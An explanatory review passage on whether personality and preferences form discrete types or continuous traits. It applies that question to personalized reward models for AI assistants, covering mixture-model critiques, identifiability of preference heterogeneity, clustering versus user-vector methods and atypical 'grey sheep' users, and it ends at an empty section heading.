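In 2018 Martin Gerlach and three co-authors reported finding four personality types in data from more than 1.5 million people who had filled in online questionnaires. The questionnaires measured the Big Five, the traits that most personality researchers use: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *On “New” Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019) explains that the team fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a population as a weighted sum of bell curves, and that the usual criteria suggested 13 clusters. Because clustering tends to produce spurious groups, the team then compared the density of people in each cluster with the density in randomized data, and only four clusters passed this test.

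The team called the four clusters average, role model, reserved and self-centred. Role models, for example, scored 0.70 standard deviations below the mean on neuroticism and 0.78 above it on conscientiousness. Two clusters appeared fairly consistently in all four datasets, and the other two in only three.

These groups are much less distinct than their names suggest. Ones and Wiernik point out that all four centres lie within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, and that the groups overlap heavily. They also argue that correlated traits always make some combinations more common than others. For example, if two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.3, there is no boundary dividing people into groups, but about 30% will be above average on both traits, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated.

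William Revelle, the only psychologist on Gerlach's team, largely agreed. In Scientific American's *Big Data Gives the “Big 5” Personality Traits a Makeover*, he compared the types to large cities. More Americans live in New York or Chicago than in other places, but most live outside the biggest cities, and someone in Pittsburgh belongs to neither New York nor Chicago.

Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets and could place only 42% of its respondents in the four types. Gerlach's team replied in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019) that their findings still stood, but shared the concern about using the types in personality assessment too soon.

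### Why mixture models find clusters that are not there

Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) made a more serious criticism in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*. They generated artificial data on two traits, with a single peak, a long tail to one side and no clusters. The best mixture model still had seven components, and three of them passed the density test as "meaningful" clusters. Those three contained 45.5% of the simulated people, close to the 42% that Freudenstein and colleagues had found in real data.

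This happens because a bell curve is symmetric. Incomes, for instance, have a long upper tail, so a single bell curve fits them badly. A mixture of two bell curves fits better, with a tall, narrow one over most earners and a low, wide one over the tail. The second curve corrects for the poor fit of the first, and the people under it may have nothing else in common.

Large samples make extra components more likely. BIC, a widely used criterion for choosing the number of components, penalises each new one. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the sample size, but the improvement in fit grows with the sample size. A new component for five traits adds up to 21 parameters. With 1,000 people, it has to reduce the average log loss by about 0.07 to be worth including. With 145,000 people, roughly the size of the first dataset Gerlach's team analysed, a reduction of 0.0009 is enough, so even a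 slight departure from a bell curve can justify another "cluster".

The density test was supposed to remove such clusters, but its randomized data kept each trait's distribution and removed only the relationships between traits. A component can therefore pass the test if the traits are related in some way, even if the population has a single peak. Katahira and colleagues found that spurious clusters appeared only when the traits were both skewed and related. They did not measure how much of the original result this explains.

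In *Reply to Katahira et al.*, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) accepted that skew can produce false clusters but argued that it could not account for their data. They divided people into the 32 possible combinations of high and low scores on five traits. Three of their types each fell clearly into one combination, and all three combinations were among the five most overpopulated relative to what would be expected from skew alone. But this expectation again assumed that the traits were unrelated, so the result rules out skew as the only cause, but not the mixture of skew and related traits that Katahira and colleagues had described.

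Gerlach and colleagues also showed that the question is hard to settle by comparing fit. They simulated 145,388 people from the skewed distribution without clusters and found that a mixture with seven components was barely distinguishable from it. They added that they had never claimed everyone could or should be assigned to a type. The two sides still disagree about how lumpy the distribution of personality is, but neither thinks it consists of separate groups.

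Other researchers have found different types. *Personality types revisited* (Kerber, Roth and Herzberg, 2021) reviewed 19 earlier studies, most of which identified three, four or five types. One type, "resilient" people with low neuroticism and high scores on the other four Big Five traits, appeared in all 19. This pattern is real, but correlations among the traits could produce it without any boundary between types.

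Kerber and colleagues applied three clustering methods to 22,820 Germans and chose a solution with five types. Two of the methods put 81% of people in the same groups. The third agreed with them on only 21% and 23% of people, about what random assignment to five similar-sized groups would produce. If the five types had clear boundaries, the three methods should agree more closely.

### Predicting outcomes

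Types might still be useful if they predict how people behave. Asendorpf (2003), in *Head-to-head Comparison of the Predictive Validity of Personality Types and Dimensions*, noted that trait scores often did much better than types at predicting other characteristics measured at the same time, but thought many such comparisons were unfair to types. Replacing five trait scores with one of three type labels discards information before the comparison starts, much as splitting a single scale does.

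Kerber and colleagues tried to make the contest fairer by measuring how close each person was to each type instead of assigning everyone a label. They used personality scores from 2005 to predict outcomes three to five years later in 14,048 people. The table gives the strongest correlation for any one type and for any one trait, ignoring whether it was positive or negative:

| Outcome | Best type | Best trait |
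|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Health | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| General risk-taking | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Patience | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Financial risk-taking | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Financial risk-taking was the only outcome Kerber and colleagues measured that the best type predicted better than the best single trait. They still see an advantage for types when an outcome depends on several traits, because one type can summarize the combination. A type is easier to describe, but a model can also use all five trait scores together. A better test would start with all five traits and check whether adding the types improves the prediction.

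Some results suggest that a type can be a good summary of a person's five trait scores. Asendorpf and Denissen (2006), in *Predictive Validity of Personality Types Versus Personality Dimensions*, followed people from early childhood to adulthood and found that types and trait scores predicted outcomes at age 22 about equally well. *Personality Traits and Types in Relation to Career Success* (2018) reports that only traits predicted objective success, but types added something to the prediction of how successful people felt.

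### Preferences for AI responses

People with similar personalities can prefer different responses. Two equally conscientious people, for example, may want different explanations of a blood test because one of them is a nurse. The psychological evidence that personality is continuous gives some reason to expect that preferences between responses are continuous too, but it can't establish this.

The success of clustered reward models does not show that people fall into distinct types, since developers choose the number of types in advance and often test on simulated users built from types. Results on real users are also hard to interpret. P-GenRM was about equally accurate with 25, 50 and 125 prototypes. This could be because its users fell into 25 or fewer types, or because their tastes were continuous and 25 prototypes covered the range well enough.

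Disagreement between users is not evidence that they fall into distinct types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the disagreement in preference datasets to vague requests, differences in response style and refusals. For example, two people with identical tastes may choose different responses to a request for "a short summary" because they interpret "short" differently.

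Researchers could in principle apply taxometric analysis here. Each user would have to answer enough questions to provide several separate measures of the same taste, such as a liking for technical language. The users would also have to come from one population, for the reasons Toffalini and colleagues give.

### Why two options may not be enough

Many preference datasets contain only a few comparisons from each person, or do not record who made them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one choice between two responses from each user is not enough to determine the distribution of tastes, even with infinitely many users.

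The proof uses the symmetry of the Bradley–Terry rule. Two people with exactly opposite tastes choose each option 50% of the time on average, as do two people with no preference. Pooled comparisons therefore show only how much more common each taste is than its exact opposite.

Take two populations that choose between a technical and a plain explanation of a blood test. In population A, 60% of people are experts, who choose the technical answer 80% of the time, and 40% are laypeople, who choose it 20% of the time. In population B, 20% are experts of the same kind and the other 80% have no preference. The share of technical choices is

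A: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

B: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

If the tastes of experts and laypeople are exactly opposite, populations A and B will also match on every other pair of responses. But personalization would help everyone in A and only a fifth of B.

A third option can separate them. Suppose the assistant also offers a layered answer, which every user scores halfway between the other two. Under the version of the Bradley–Terry rule for three options, the shares are:

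| Answer chosen | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 40.0% | 38.1% |
| Plain | 31.4% | 29.5% |
| Layered | 28.6% | 32.4% |

People with a strong taste in either direction tend to avoid the middle option, so their opposite tastes no longer cancel out, and the middle option loses votes in population A.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that having each user choose once among three responses is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that a user's score be a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough, and that the responses users see be unrelated to their tastes. It also assumes an unlimited number of users. In the example, about 1,000 people would usually be enough to tell population A from population B. Distinguishing two types from a smooth spread of equally strong tastes would take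 many more people, because the shares choosing each response would differ by less.

They tested the idea on simulated users with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice. When users chose between two options, the clustering method predicted the choices of the opposite personalities with 51.5% and 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With three options, it reached 58.4% for both, although accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models given each user's true type and more data reached 71% to 77%. Three options therefore helped, but the method still couldn't recover most of the structure from one choice per person.

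The method assumes a fixed number of types, though Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences "most likely lie on a continuous spectrum". They defend types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data.

Developers can also keep two options per question and ask each user many varied questions, as long as they record who gave each answer. A reward model with more features requires more questions, so methods such as PReF, which describe a user with about six numbers, need only a few.

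Asking people the same question twice can also provide evidence of lasting differences between them. Saravanan and colleagues show that an even split between two responses can arise in three ways: people choose inconsistently, they have lasting but opposite tastes, or they have no preference and the interface forces them to pick. In the first case, two answers from the same person disagree as often as answers from two different people, which is half the time. If half the users choose one response 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, one person's two answers disagree only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The 18-percentage-point gap comes entirely from lasting differences between people. Users who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the gap look larger.

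A gap of this kind still does not show that there are types, since a continuous spread of tastes also produces one. It also does not distinguish inconsistent users from those who have no preference. Developers can tell these apart only if the interface lets people decline to choose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly notes that when people are forced to choose, a dataset records a firm preference and a reluctant guess in the same way, although a developer might want to weight them differently.

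When users differ, anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn even the average of their reward functions, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). So even a developer who wants only the single model with the highest average reward needs to know something about how individuals differ.

### Continuous traits and yes-or-no decisions

Some facts about users are categorical, such as whether a person is pregnant or has a transplanted kidney. An assistant can store such facts without any theory of psychological types, and they may matter more to a medical answer than any personality trait.

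People may also need to make categorical decisions about a continuous trait. Toffalini and colleagues note that the difficulties linked to ADHD increase steadily with symptom severity, with no sign of a threshold. A clinic still has to decide whom to treat. They argue that severity, risk and the expected benefit of support can justify a practical cut-off, as long as nobody mistakes it for a natural boundary.

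An assistant that explains blood tests faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to tell someone to call a doctor today. The risk from a potassium level rises gradually, but the assistant must either give that advice or not. As with the age threshold for ChatGPT for Teens, the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For people very close to the right cut-off, the two options are about equally good, so a small error in estimating their risk does little harm. Putting the cut-off in the wrong place does more harm, because everyone between it and the right one gets the wrong advice.

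## Which approach predicts preferences better?

Researchers first compared the two approaches on a large scale in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In those systems, methods that modelled users individually usually predicted preferences better than methods that grouped users into clusters. The results for AI assistants are less clear, partly because a single good model for everyone often predicts real users' choices as well as either approach.

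### Recommender systems

*Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 1998) compared several ways to predict what one person will like from what other people liked. It used data on visits to parts of Microsoft's website, two weeks of American television viewing, and film ratings.

The cluster model assumed that each user belonged to one of a small number of hidden types, and that once a user's type is known, knowing that they like one item doesn't help predict whether they like another. The program learned the types from the data and chose how many to use.

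Its main rival had no types. To predict a rating, this method found the people who had rated the same item and weighted each by the correlation between their past ratings and the user's:

prediction = user's average + Σ weight × (other person's rating − that person's average) / Σ |weight|

Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5 stars. One viewer, whose correlation with the user is 0.8, rated a film one star above their own average. Another, with a correlation of −0.4, rated it one star below theirs. The prediction is 3.5 + (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.2 = 4.5 stars. The second viewer tends to disagree with the user, so their low rating raises the prediction. In effect, the method builds a different reference group for every user.

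Under a wide range of conditions, this correlation method predicted better than the clusters. So did Bayesian networks, which predicted each item from a few others. For example, they predicted whether someone watched *Melrose Place* from whether they watched *Friends* and *Beverly Hills, 90210*. But another method that compared individual users, using a different measure of similarity, did poorly, as the clusters did. The study is therefore stronger evidence against that cluster model than for individual models in general.

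The correlation method works poorly when two people have rated few items in common. Matrix factorization avoids this problem by giving every user and every item a short vector and fitting all the vectors together, as factorized reward models do. It became popular during the Netflix Prize (2006–2009), a contest to improve Netflix's rating predictions. The data contained about 100 million ratings from 480,000 people, or roughly 200 each. With that much data, a system can estimate many numbers per person, so there is little reason to assign each person to a type instead.

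A single vector can still describe someone badly. A person who likes cooking and motorcycles may get a vector between the two that matches neither. PinnerSage, a system Pinterest described in 2020, therefore sorts each person's activity into clusters and represents each cluster separately. Unlike user types, these clusters group the interests of one person.

Thousands of people rated the same film on Netflix, but most responses from an AI assistant have only one reader. A reward model therefore has to use the text of a response to predict how much someone will like it, often without other people's ratings of that response.

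### Collaborative filtering for reward models

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) draws all its comparisons from one survey of 25,993 pairs of responses, so many users judge the same ones. It links each user to the responses they preferred or rejected, and a neural network passes information along these links. If Ana and Ben have judged the same response, and Ben and Carla have judged another, Carla's choices can help to estimate the vector that represents Ana's preferences, even if Ana and Carla have judged none of the same responses. A new user gets a weighted average of the vectors of people who made similar choices, so the system doesn't need retraining.

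The test used 10,000 simulated users, divided equally between two tastes or between four. They made eight comparisons each in the version with two tastes and 16 in the version with four. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of these users on new pairs:

| Method | Two tastes | Four tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Single shared model | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 61.1% | 56.0% |
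| PAL | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Separate model for each true group | 64.5% | 61.5% |

CoPL was nearly as accurate as a system that was given each user's group, and slightly more accurate when there were four groups. In the version with two groups, the model shared by all users was right about 75% of the time when both groups preferred the same response, but only 50% of the time when they disagreed. Personalization can therefore help only on pairs of responses that people disagree about, and averaging over all pairs hides much of its effect.

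CoPL also uses something like types. Its reward model contains eight specialized components and uses each person's vector to assign them to one. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference when they used several components per person, so they kept one to save computation. Users with the same simulated taste tended to share a component.

### Bias and variance

A system that sorts users into only a few types groups together people who want different things, and treating them alike causes an error called bias. Adding types reduces this bias but leaves less data on each type, so the system's estimates depend more on chance.

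Suppose 100 users are spread evenly along a scale from −1 to 1, and each observation of a user has a noise variance of 10. The system puts everyone in the right type and uses the average of all the observations in that type. With K types and n observations per user, the expected squared error is

1 / (3K²) + 10K / (100n)

The left-hand term is the bias and the right-hand term is the variance.

| Types | 3 observations per user | 30 observations per user |
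|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 100 (one per user) | 3.33 | 0.33 |

The best number of types here rises from three to six as the amount of data grows. The bottom row understates how well individual models can perform, because it models each person using only that person's data. User vectors and shrinkage both use data from other people as well.

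*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) analyses both approaches for reward models. The individual approach is a factorized reward model, in which each user has their own weights on shared features. The cluster approach uses the same features but allows only K sets of weights.

For each approach, Park and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the assistant can fall short of the best one for its users. The limit for individual weights shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per user, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The limit for clusters has one term that shrinks with the fourth root, so halving that term takes 16 times as many comparisons. Another term comes from differences between members of the same cluster, and more data cannot remove it. Adding clusters reduces this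 second term but increases the variance, as in the table.

These limits do not show that clusters learn more slowly. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their method of proof, which had to cover every possible way of assigning users to clusters. The limit for clusters, as stated, also depends on the number of comparisons per user, not per cluster, so it does not reflect any benefit from pooling data within clusters, which is the main reason to use them. The result for individual weights is firmer, because Park and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the square-root rate in the worst case.

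Both guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- Every user's score is exactly a weighted sum of the same features.
- Users' weights vary along every dimension of those features.
- Any two sets of features that predict the same choices are the same apart from a rotation.
- There are enough comparisons to estimate how the features vary together.

A population that consists of two types breaks the second assumption as soon as there are more than two features.

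Park and colleagues also tested both approaches on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five annotators who had made the most comparisons. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with individual weights for each annotator and a model with two clusters both predicted choices significantly better than a single shared model. But each annotator supplied 5,373 comparisons for training, so the test is weak evidence about users who supply only ten.

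### Which features a population can teach

A factorized reward model can learn a feature only if that feature affects some user's choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) tries to turn this into an exact condition for successful personalization. It measures regret, which is how much worse the response with the highest estimated score is for a user than the response that user would actually like best. According to its theorem, total regret stays below a fixed limit if the users' vectors together span every direction that can change the best response. Otherwise, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

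A system with two features, technical detail and reassurance, cannot learn to recognize reassurance if experts all have the vector (2, 0) and laypeople all have (−2, 0), because nobody's choices depend on it. The two vectors point in opposite directions, so they span only one dimension. Adding some worried experts with the vector (2, 3) would solve the problem. In general, K types have only K different vectors, which span at most K dimensions however many users there are, so a system cannot learn six independent features from a population of four types.

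This limit matters when a new user cares about a feature that no one in the population cares about. It doesn't harm the people already in the population, because that feature never changes which response is best for them. But a developer who recruits annotators from a few narrow groups may be unable to personalize for anyone else, even with millions of comparisons.

The theorem behind Kang's stronger claim, that diversity is necessary for bounded regret, appears to rest on assumptions that already guarantee diversity. It assumes that every user's favourite response beats all the others by at least a fixed margin, and that the possible models form a closed and bounded set. A wrong model that almost reproduces every user's scores must then choose the same favourites, because its errors are too small to overcome the margin. The diversity condition therefore always holds, and the case in which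 regret keeps growing never arises. Kang's result for comparisons collected in advance also reaches the fast learning rate without assuming diversity. The theorem is therefore not a reason to reject types, although the point about new users still stands.

Kang's simulation doesn't settle the matter either. It used ten users whose vectors spanned all ten dimensions, and regret soon nearly stopped growing. Testing the claim would also have required a population whose vectors didn't span every dimension.

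### Comparisons with a single shared model

Kang was partly responding to a discouraging result. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, had retested the main personalized reward models on the same data with the same language models. One dataset consisted of summaries of Reddit posts, with users who had one of two simple preferences about style. The other was PRISM, with its varied conversations. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of new users after seeing some of their comparisons:

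| Method | User model | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared model | None | 74% | 78% |
| PAL | Blend of prototypes | 87% | 71% |
| LoRe | Blend of scoring functions | 83% | 66% |
| Variational preference learning | Distribution over a user vector | 69% | 68% |
| PReF | User vector | 65% | 74% |

The blends did best on the summaries, where two styles described everyone. On PRISM, the shared model beat every personalized one, and PReF, which puts the fewest restrictions on its user vectors, came closest. According to *P-GenRM*, existing personalized reward models reduce varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles and adapt poorly to new users who have given little feedback. These weaknesses may help explain the PRISM results.

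Implementation details mattered as much as the kind of user model. Rezk and colleagues also tried a shared model that averaged its scores over every word of a response, and it was only 62% accurate on PRISM. Results also differ between research groups. LoRe's 66% on PRISM falls between what its developers reported and what Lee and colleagues found when they retested it. The groups used different language models and may have divided the data differently, so it makes sense to compare methods only within a single test.

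Better predictions also did not reliably lead to better answers. Training a separate assistant for each user would take a lot of computing power, so Rezk and colleagues used the reward models to steer a shared one. At each step, the system adds the reward model's score for each possible next word (or part of a word) to the language model's own score, then picks the word with the highest total. They checked whether these combined scores still ranked the user's preferred summary above the rejected one. LoRe kept an accuracy of about 81%. Variational preference learning fell to about 60%, slightly below the 62 to 65% that the language models achieved without a reward model.

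Rezk and colleagues then had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured how many words matched the researchers' own titles. Steering with reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points produced almost equally good titles. For language models with three billion parameters or more, putting a few of the person's past choices into the prompt worked better than steering with a reward model. With the largest model, it beat the best reward model by about three points on the word-matching measure.

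This method stores individual examples, much as ChatGPT's memory stores individual facts, and the language model generalizes from them. It uses neither types nor a user vector. But writing titles is a poor substitute for answering questions. The rejected titles in this dataset came from other papers on similar subjects, so a reward model could often pick the right title by its subject matter, without any information about the author's taste.

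### How much there is to gain

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, estimated how much a reward model could gain from knowing what a particular person wants. They used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy and relevance, although the answers that avoided the list scored slightly lower.

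With no information about the user, the best model tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. It could do this because many personal wishes are widely shared. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice about talking to their supervisor, which most people in that position would find useful. When the model was given the user's list, it picked the right answer 98 to 99% of the time.

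The remaining gap of more than 20 points shows that knowing what a person wants from a particular answer helps a lot. But the gap probably overstates what personalization could achieve in practice, because the answers were written to follow or avoid the same list that the model received.

Existing personalized models achieved little of this gain. Four of them, including PAL and variational preference learning, scored between 49 and 68% without a user profile. Adding profiles based on users' earlier questions often helped, but the best result was only 71%. The benchmark put these methods at a disadvantage because it has only one question per user, and most of them learn from several comparisons by the same person. Ma and colleagues had to replace PAL's individually fitted weights with a network that predicted them from the profile.

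Accuracy also depended on how the system used the profile. General reward models became less accurate when a user's past questions were added directly to the input. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a second model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the current answer. That list applies to only one question, whereas most types and user vectors stay the same across questions.

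### Routing and retrieval

A label can sometimes be easier to use than richer information. *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compares ways to infer which style of response someone wants from how they write. In each run, the benchmark randomly links ten traits of users' writing to ten styles of response, so enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and a different style in the next. A model therefore can't succeed by relying on stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like.

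The random links also cancel out the biases of the language model that judges the answers. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, its rating from a conventional judge of personalization rose from 0.81 to 1.78. They proved that in APM, a system that ignores the user will on average perform the same as the baseline.

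They tested three methods:

- Routing uses a classifier to pick one of 20 instructions, such as "be persuasive" or "avoid being persuasive".
- Retrieval finds three earlier users with similar conversations and gives the model examples or summaries of what they preferred.
- Prompt optimization turns the user's conversations into a continuous vector and feeds it to the model.

With Qwen-3.5-27B, routing won 1.79 comparisons against an unpersonalized answer for every one it lost, while the two versions of retrieval won 1.17 and 1.16. Routing's ratio rose to 2.21 with four past conversations per user instead of two. Spohn and colleagues tested prompt optimization only on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where it won as often as it lost, while routing won 1.40 times for every loss.

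This result favors discrete labels, but it doesn't show that continuous models are worse in general. Prompt optimization relied on a text encoder that mostly captured a conversation's subject rather than its style, so the vector contained little of the relevant information. Routing improved to 1.90 when the classifier learned from each user's scores for all 20 instructions instead of only the best one. Detailed measurements therefore helped even though the system followed only one instruction at a time.

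The simulated users in the main test suited routing particularly well because each had only one of the ten traits or its opposite, which made 20 possible kinds of user. When each user had two traits, there were 180 possible kinds, and routing's figure fell to 1.68, still well ahead of retrieval.

### What simulated users build in

Many comparisons of types and vectors depend on simulated users, whose designers have to decide in advance how tastes vary. The tests described so far made very different choices:

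| Test | Simulated users | Possible tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 10,000 | 2 or 4 |
| Spohn and colleagues | 5,000 | 20 or 180 |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 | Any weighting of three qualities |
| Zollo and colleagues | 1,000 | Any weighted average of ten reward models |
| Kang | 10 | Any vector in ten dimensions |

Pooling data works unrealistically well when there are only a few possible tastes. In Choi and colleagues' version with four tastes, every user had exactly the same preferences as 2,499 others, so combining each group's 40,000 comparisons introduced no bias. This favours types and prototypes, but also CoPL's user vectors, which rely heavily on data from similar users. No two real users have exactly the same preferences, so pooling their data introduces some bias.

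A continuous population can instead bias the result toward continuous models. LoRe with ten scoring functions could in principle represent every one of Zollo and colleagues' users exactly, while a handful of types could not. If LoRe predicted these users' preferences better than clusters did, the result would partly reflect how the researchers had built the users.

Results are therefore more informative when the approach favored by a test's design loses. Kim and colleagues' users had continuous weights, but clusters predicted their preferences better than user vectors did when data were scarce. The shortage of data mattered more than the true shape of the population. In the two-taste version of Choi and colleagues' test, PAL's prototypes did worse than the shared model even though the users belonged to clear groups. PAL failed to learn these groups, although it could have represented them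 perfectly.

Scripted users are also often more consistent than people. A single choice is enough to identify a scripted user who always picks the more technical answer, whereas identifying an expert with confidence took three choices in the blood test example. A method that needs eight comparisons from scripted users may need several times as many from real ones.

A fairer simulation would run every method on both kinds of population, with realistic inconsistency and the same number of comparisons per user. It would also include a carefully tuned shared model, because the choice of baseline can determine the result. In Rezk and colleagues' test on PRISM, every personalized method did worse than the better of the two shared models, but most did better than the other.

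## How each approach treats atypical users

Most of the tests described so far report average accuracy, which can hide large differences between people. A system that averages 78% might predict every user's choices equally well, or it might be right 85% of the time for five users in six and 43% for the sixth, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Users can be atypical in three ways. Some belong to a small group, such as transplant patients, who may want a blood test explained in ways that few other people do. Some fall between types, like a veterinary nurse, who is partly an expert and partly a layperson. Others are unlike any other user, such as a retired biochemist who wants only the chemistry and no medical interpretation.

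Research on recommender systems has similar categories. The survey *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes "grey sheep" as users who do not consistently agree or disagree with any group, and "black sheep" as users who never agree or disagree with any group. Many researchers call both kinds grey sheep.

### Members of small groups

A types model can serve a small group very well, but only if one of its types represents that group. Clustering methods that minimize average error often use an extra type to split a large group instead. Suppose 2% of users are three units from the centre of the nearest type, where one unit is the standard deviation within a large type. Giving them their own type reduces the average squared error by about 0.02 × 3² = 0.18. Splitting a type that contains 40% of users reduces it by about 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.26, because a median split captures 64% of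 the variance. The method will therefore split the large type, even though it already suited its members fairly well.

Continuous models can also miss what makes a user atypical. If a developer limits the model to six dimensions, training will favour the six that explain the most users' choices overall, and a dimension that matters to only 2% of users is unlikely to be among them.

Whether a group counts as small also depends on whom the system compares it with. *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) found that some countries have their own musical mainstream alongside the global one. A listener with typical taste for such a country can look unusual in worldwide data.

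### Users between types

Suppose a user chooses the technical answer half the time, while experts choose it 80% of the time and laypeople 20%, as before. Each technical choice cancels one plain choice in the odds, so only the difference between the two counts matters. After nine choices, there is a 49% chance that the split is five to four. In the other 51% of cases, one style leads by at least three, and the system assigns the user to a type with odds of at least 64 to 1.

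Collecting more choices makes this worse. After 99 choices, the odds will favor one type over the other by at least 64 to 1 for about 84% of such users.

A developer can catch the mistake by checking separately whether the chosen type fits the user. An expert should pick the technical answer about 79 times in 99, so someone who picks it 51 times is clearly not an expert. But this check doesn't work well after only nine choices, because a real expert picks the technical answer six times or fewer in 26% of cases.

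If the user has no preference between the two styles, getting the wrong one does little harm. The type's other assumptions, such as that experts dislike reassurance, do more harm.

Membership weights and user vectors avoid this error because they can predict 50%. However, a single position on a scale still can't describe someone who wants technical answers about their kidneys and plain ones about everything else.

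### Users far from everyone

Continuous models have more trouble with extreme users when data are scarce. With the shrinkage formula and the earlier figures, a user's own data get a weight of 17% after two observations. The model will therefore place someone three standard deviations above the average at about 0.17 × 3 = 0.5 standard deviations above it, which is 2.5 too low.

The expected squared errors show who pays for shrinkage:

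| Observations | Shrinkage, all users on average | Shrinkage, user three standard deviations out | Own average alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 6.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Shrinkage is the best policy for the whole population, but this user would be better served by an estimate based only on their own data. After ten observations, the same is true of anyone more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, which is 8% of users if the trait follows a bell curve. A developer can reduce the problem by assuming that extreme users are more common than a bell curve implies, so that the system shrinks surprising data less. With only two observations, though, the system can't distinguish an unusual person from an ordinary one who made two unusual choices.

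A type-based model could be more accurate at first. If it has five equal groups and puts this user in the top one, whose average is 1.4, its estimate is off by 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the continuous model. But its error stays at 1.6 however long the person uses the assistant, while the continuous model's error shrinks towards zero.

Few people are three standard deviations from the average on any one trait, but many are unusual in some respect. If users differ on six independent scales, 24% of them are more than two standard deviations from the average on at least one.

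### Grey sheep

*Fulfilling the Needs of Gray-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems, A Clustering Solution* (Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett, 2011) studies a film recommender that sorts users into clusters. Users counted as grey sheep if their ratings were not similar enough to those of any cluster. There were 18 among 943 users on MovieLens, a film rating site, and 157 among 1,214 on FilmTrust, a smaller site. The average prediction error for grey sheep was 2.2% higher than for all users on MovieLens and 9.1% higher on FilmTrust.

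Predicting grey sheep's ratings from the films' genres, directors, actors and reviews, instead of from other users' ratings, reduced these errors by 5.4% and 11.4%. This suggests that when no other user is very similar, an assistant should rely more on the content of the request and less on other users.

Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett also concluded that a large number of grey sheep can make recommendations worse for everyone else, because the average error on FilmTrust was 1.33% lower without them. But the 157 grey sheep had a 9.1% higher error, so excluding them would lower the average by about 1.35% even if everyone else's recommendations stayed the same. This result is therefore not evidence that grey sheep harm other users.

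Models that represent users as vectors also struggle to predict what atypical users will like. In *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?*, Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017) applied matrix factorization to 123,053 MovieLens users and defined grey sheep as the 6% with the most unusual ratings. The median error for grey sheep was 1.18 stars, compared with 0.78 for other users. Lack of data can't explain this, because grey sheep had rated 103 films each on average. Some of them may rate films inconsistently, in which case no model could predict their ratings well.

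Gras and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Training a model only on grey sheep made their median error 8% higher.
- Giving grey sheep more weight in a model trained on everyone did not help.
- Training a separate model for each of 300 grey sheep, using that person's ratings and those of the 1,500 most similar ordinary users, cut the median error by 9%. It helped 72% of them.

They also report that more than 82% of these grey sheep could get an improvement of over 10%. That figure is less convincing. When the third remedy had not helped someone enough, they tried up to 500 random sets of ordinary users until one worked, so some of those successes were probably luck.

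The failure of the model trained only on grey sheep suggests that grouping them into a single "other" type would serve them badly, because they have little in common except that they differ from other people. They still benefited from ordinary users' data, but each needed a different selection of it.

### Listeners outside the mainstream

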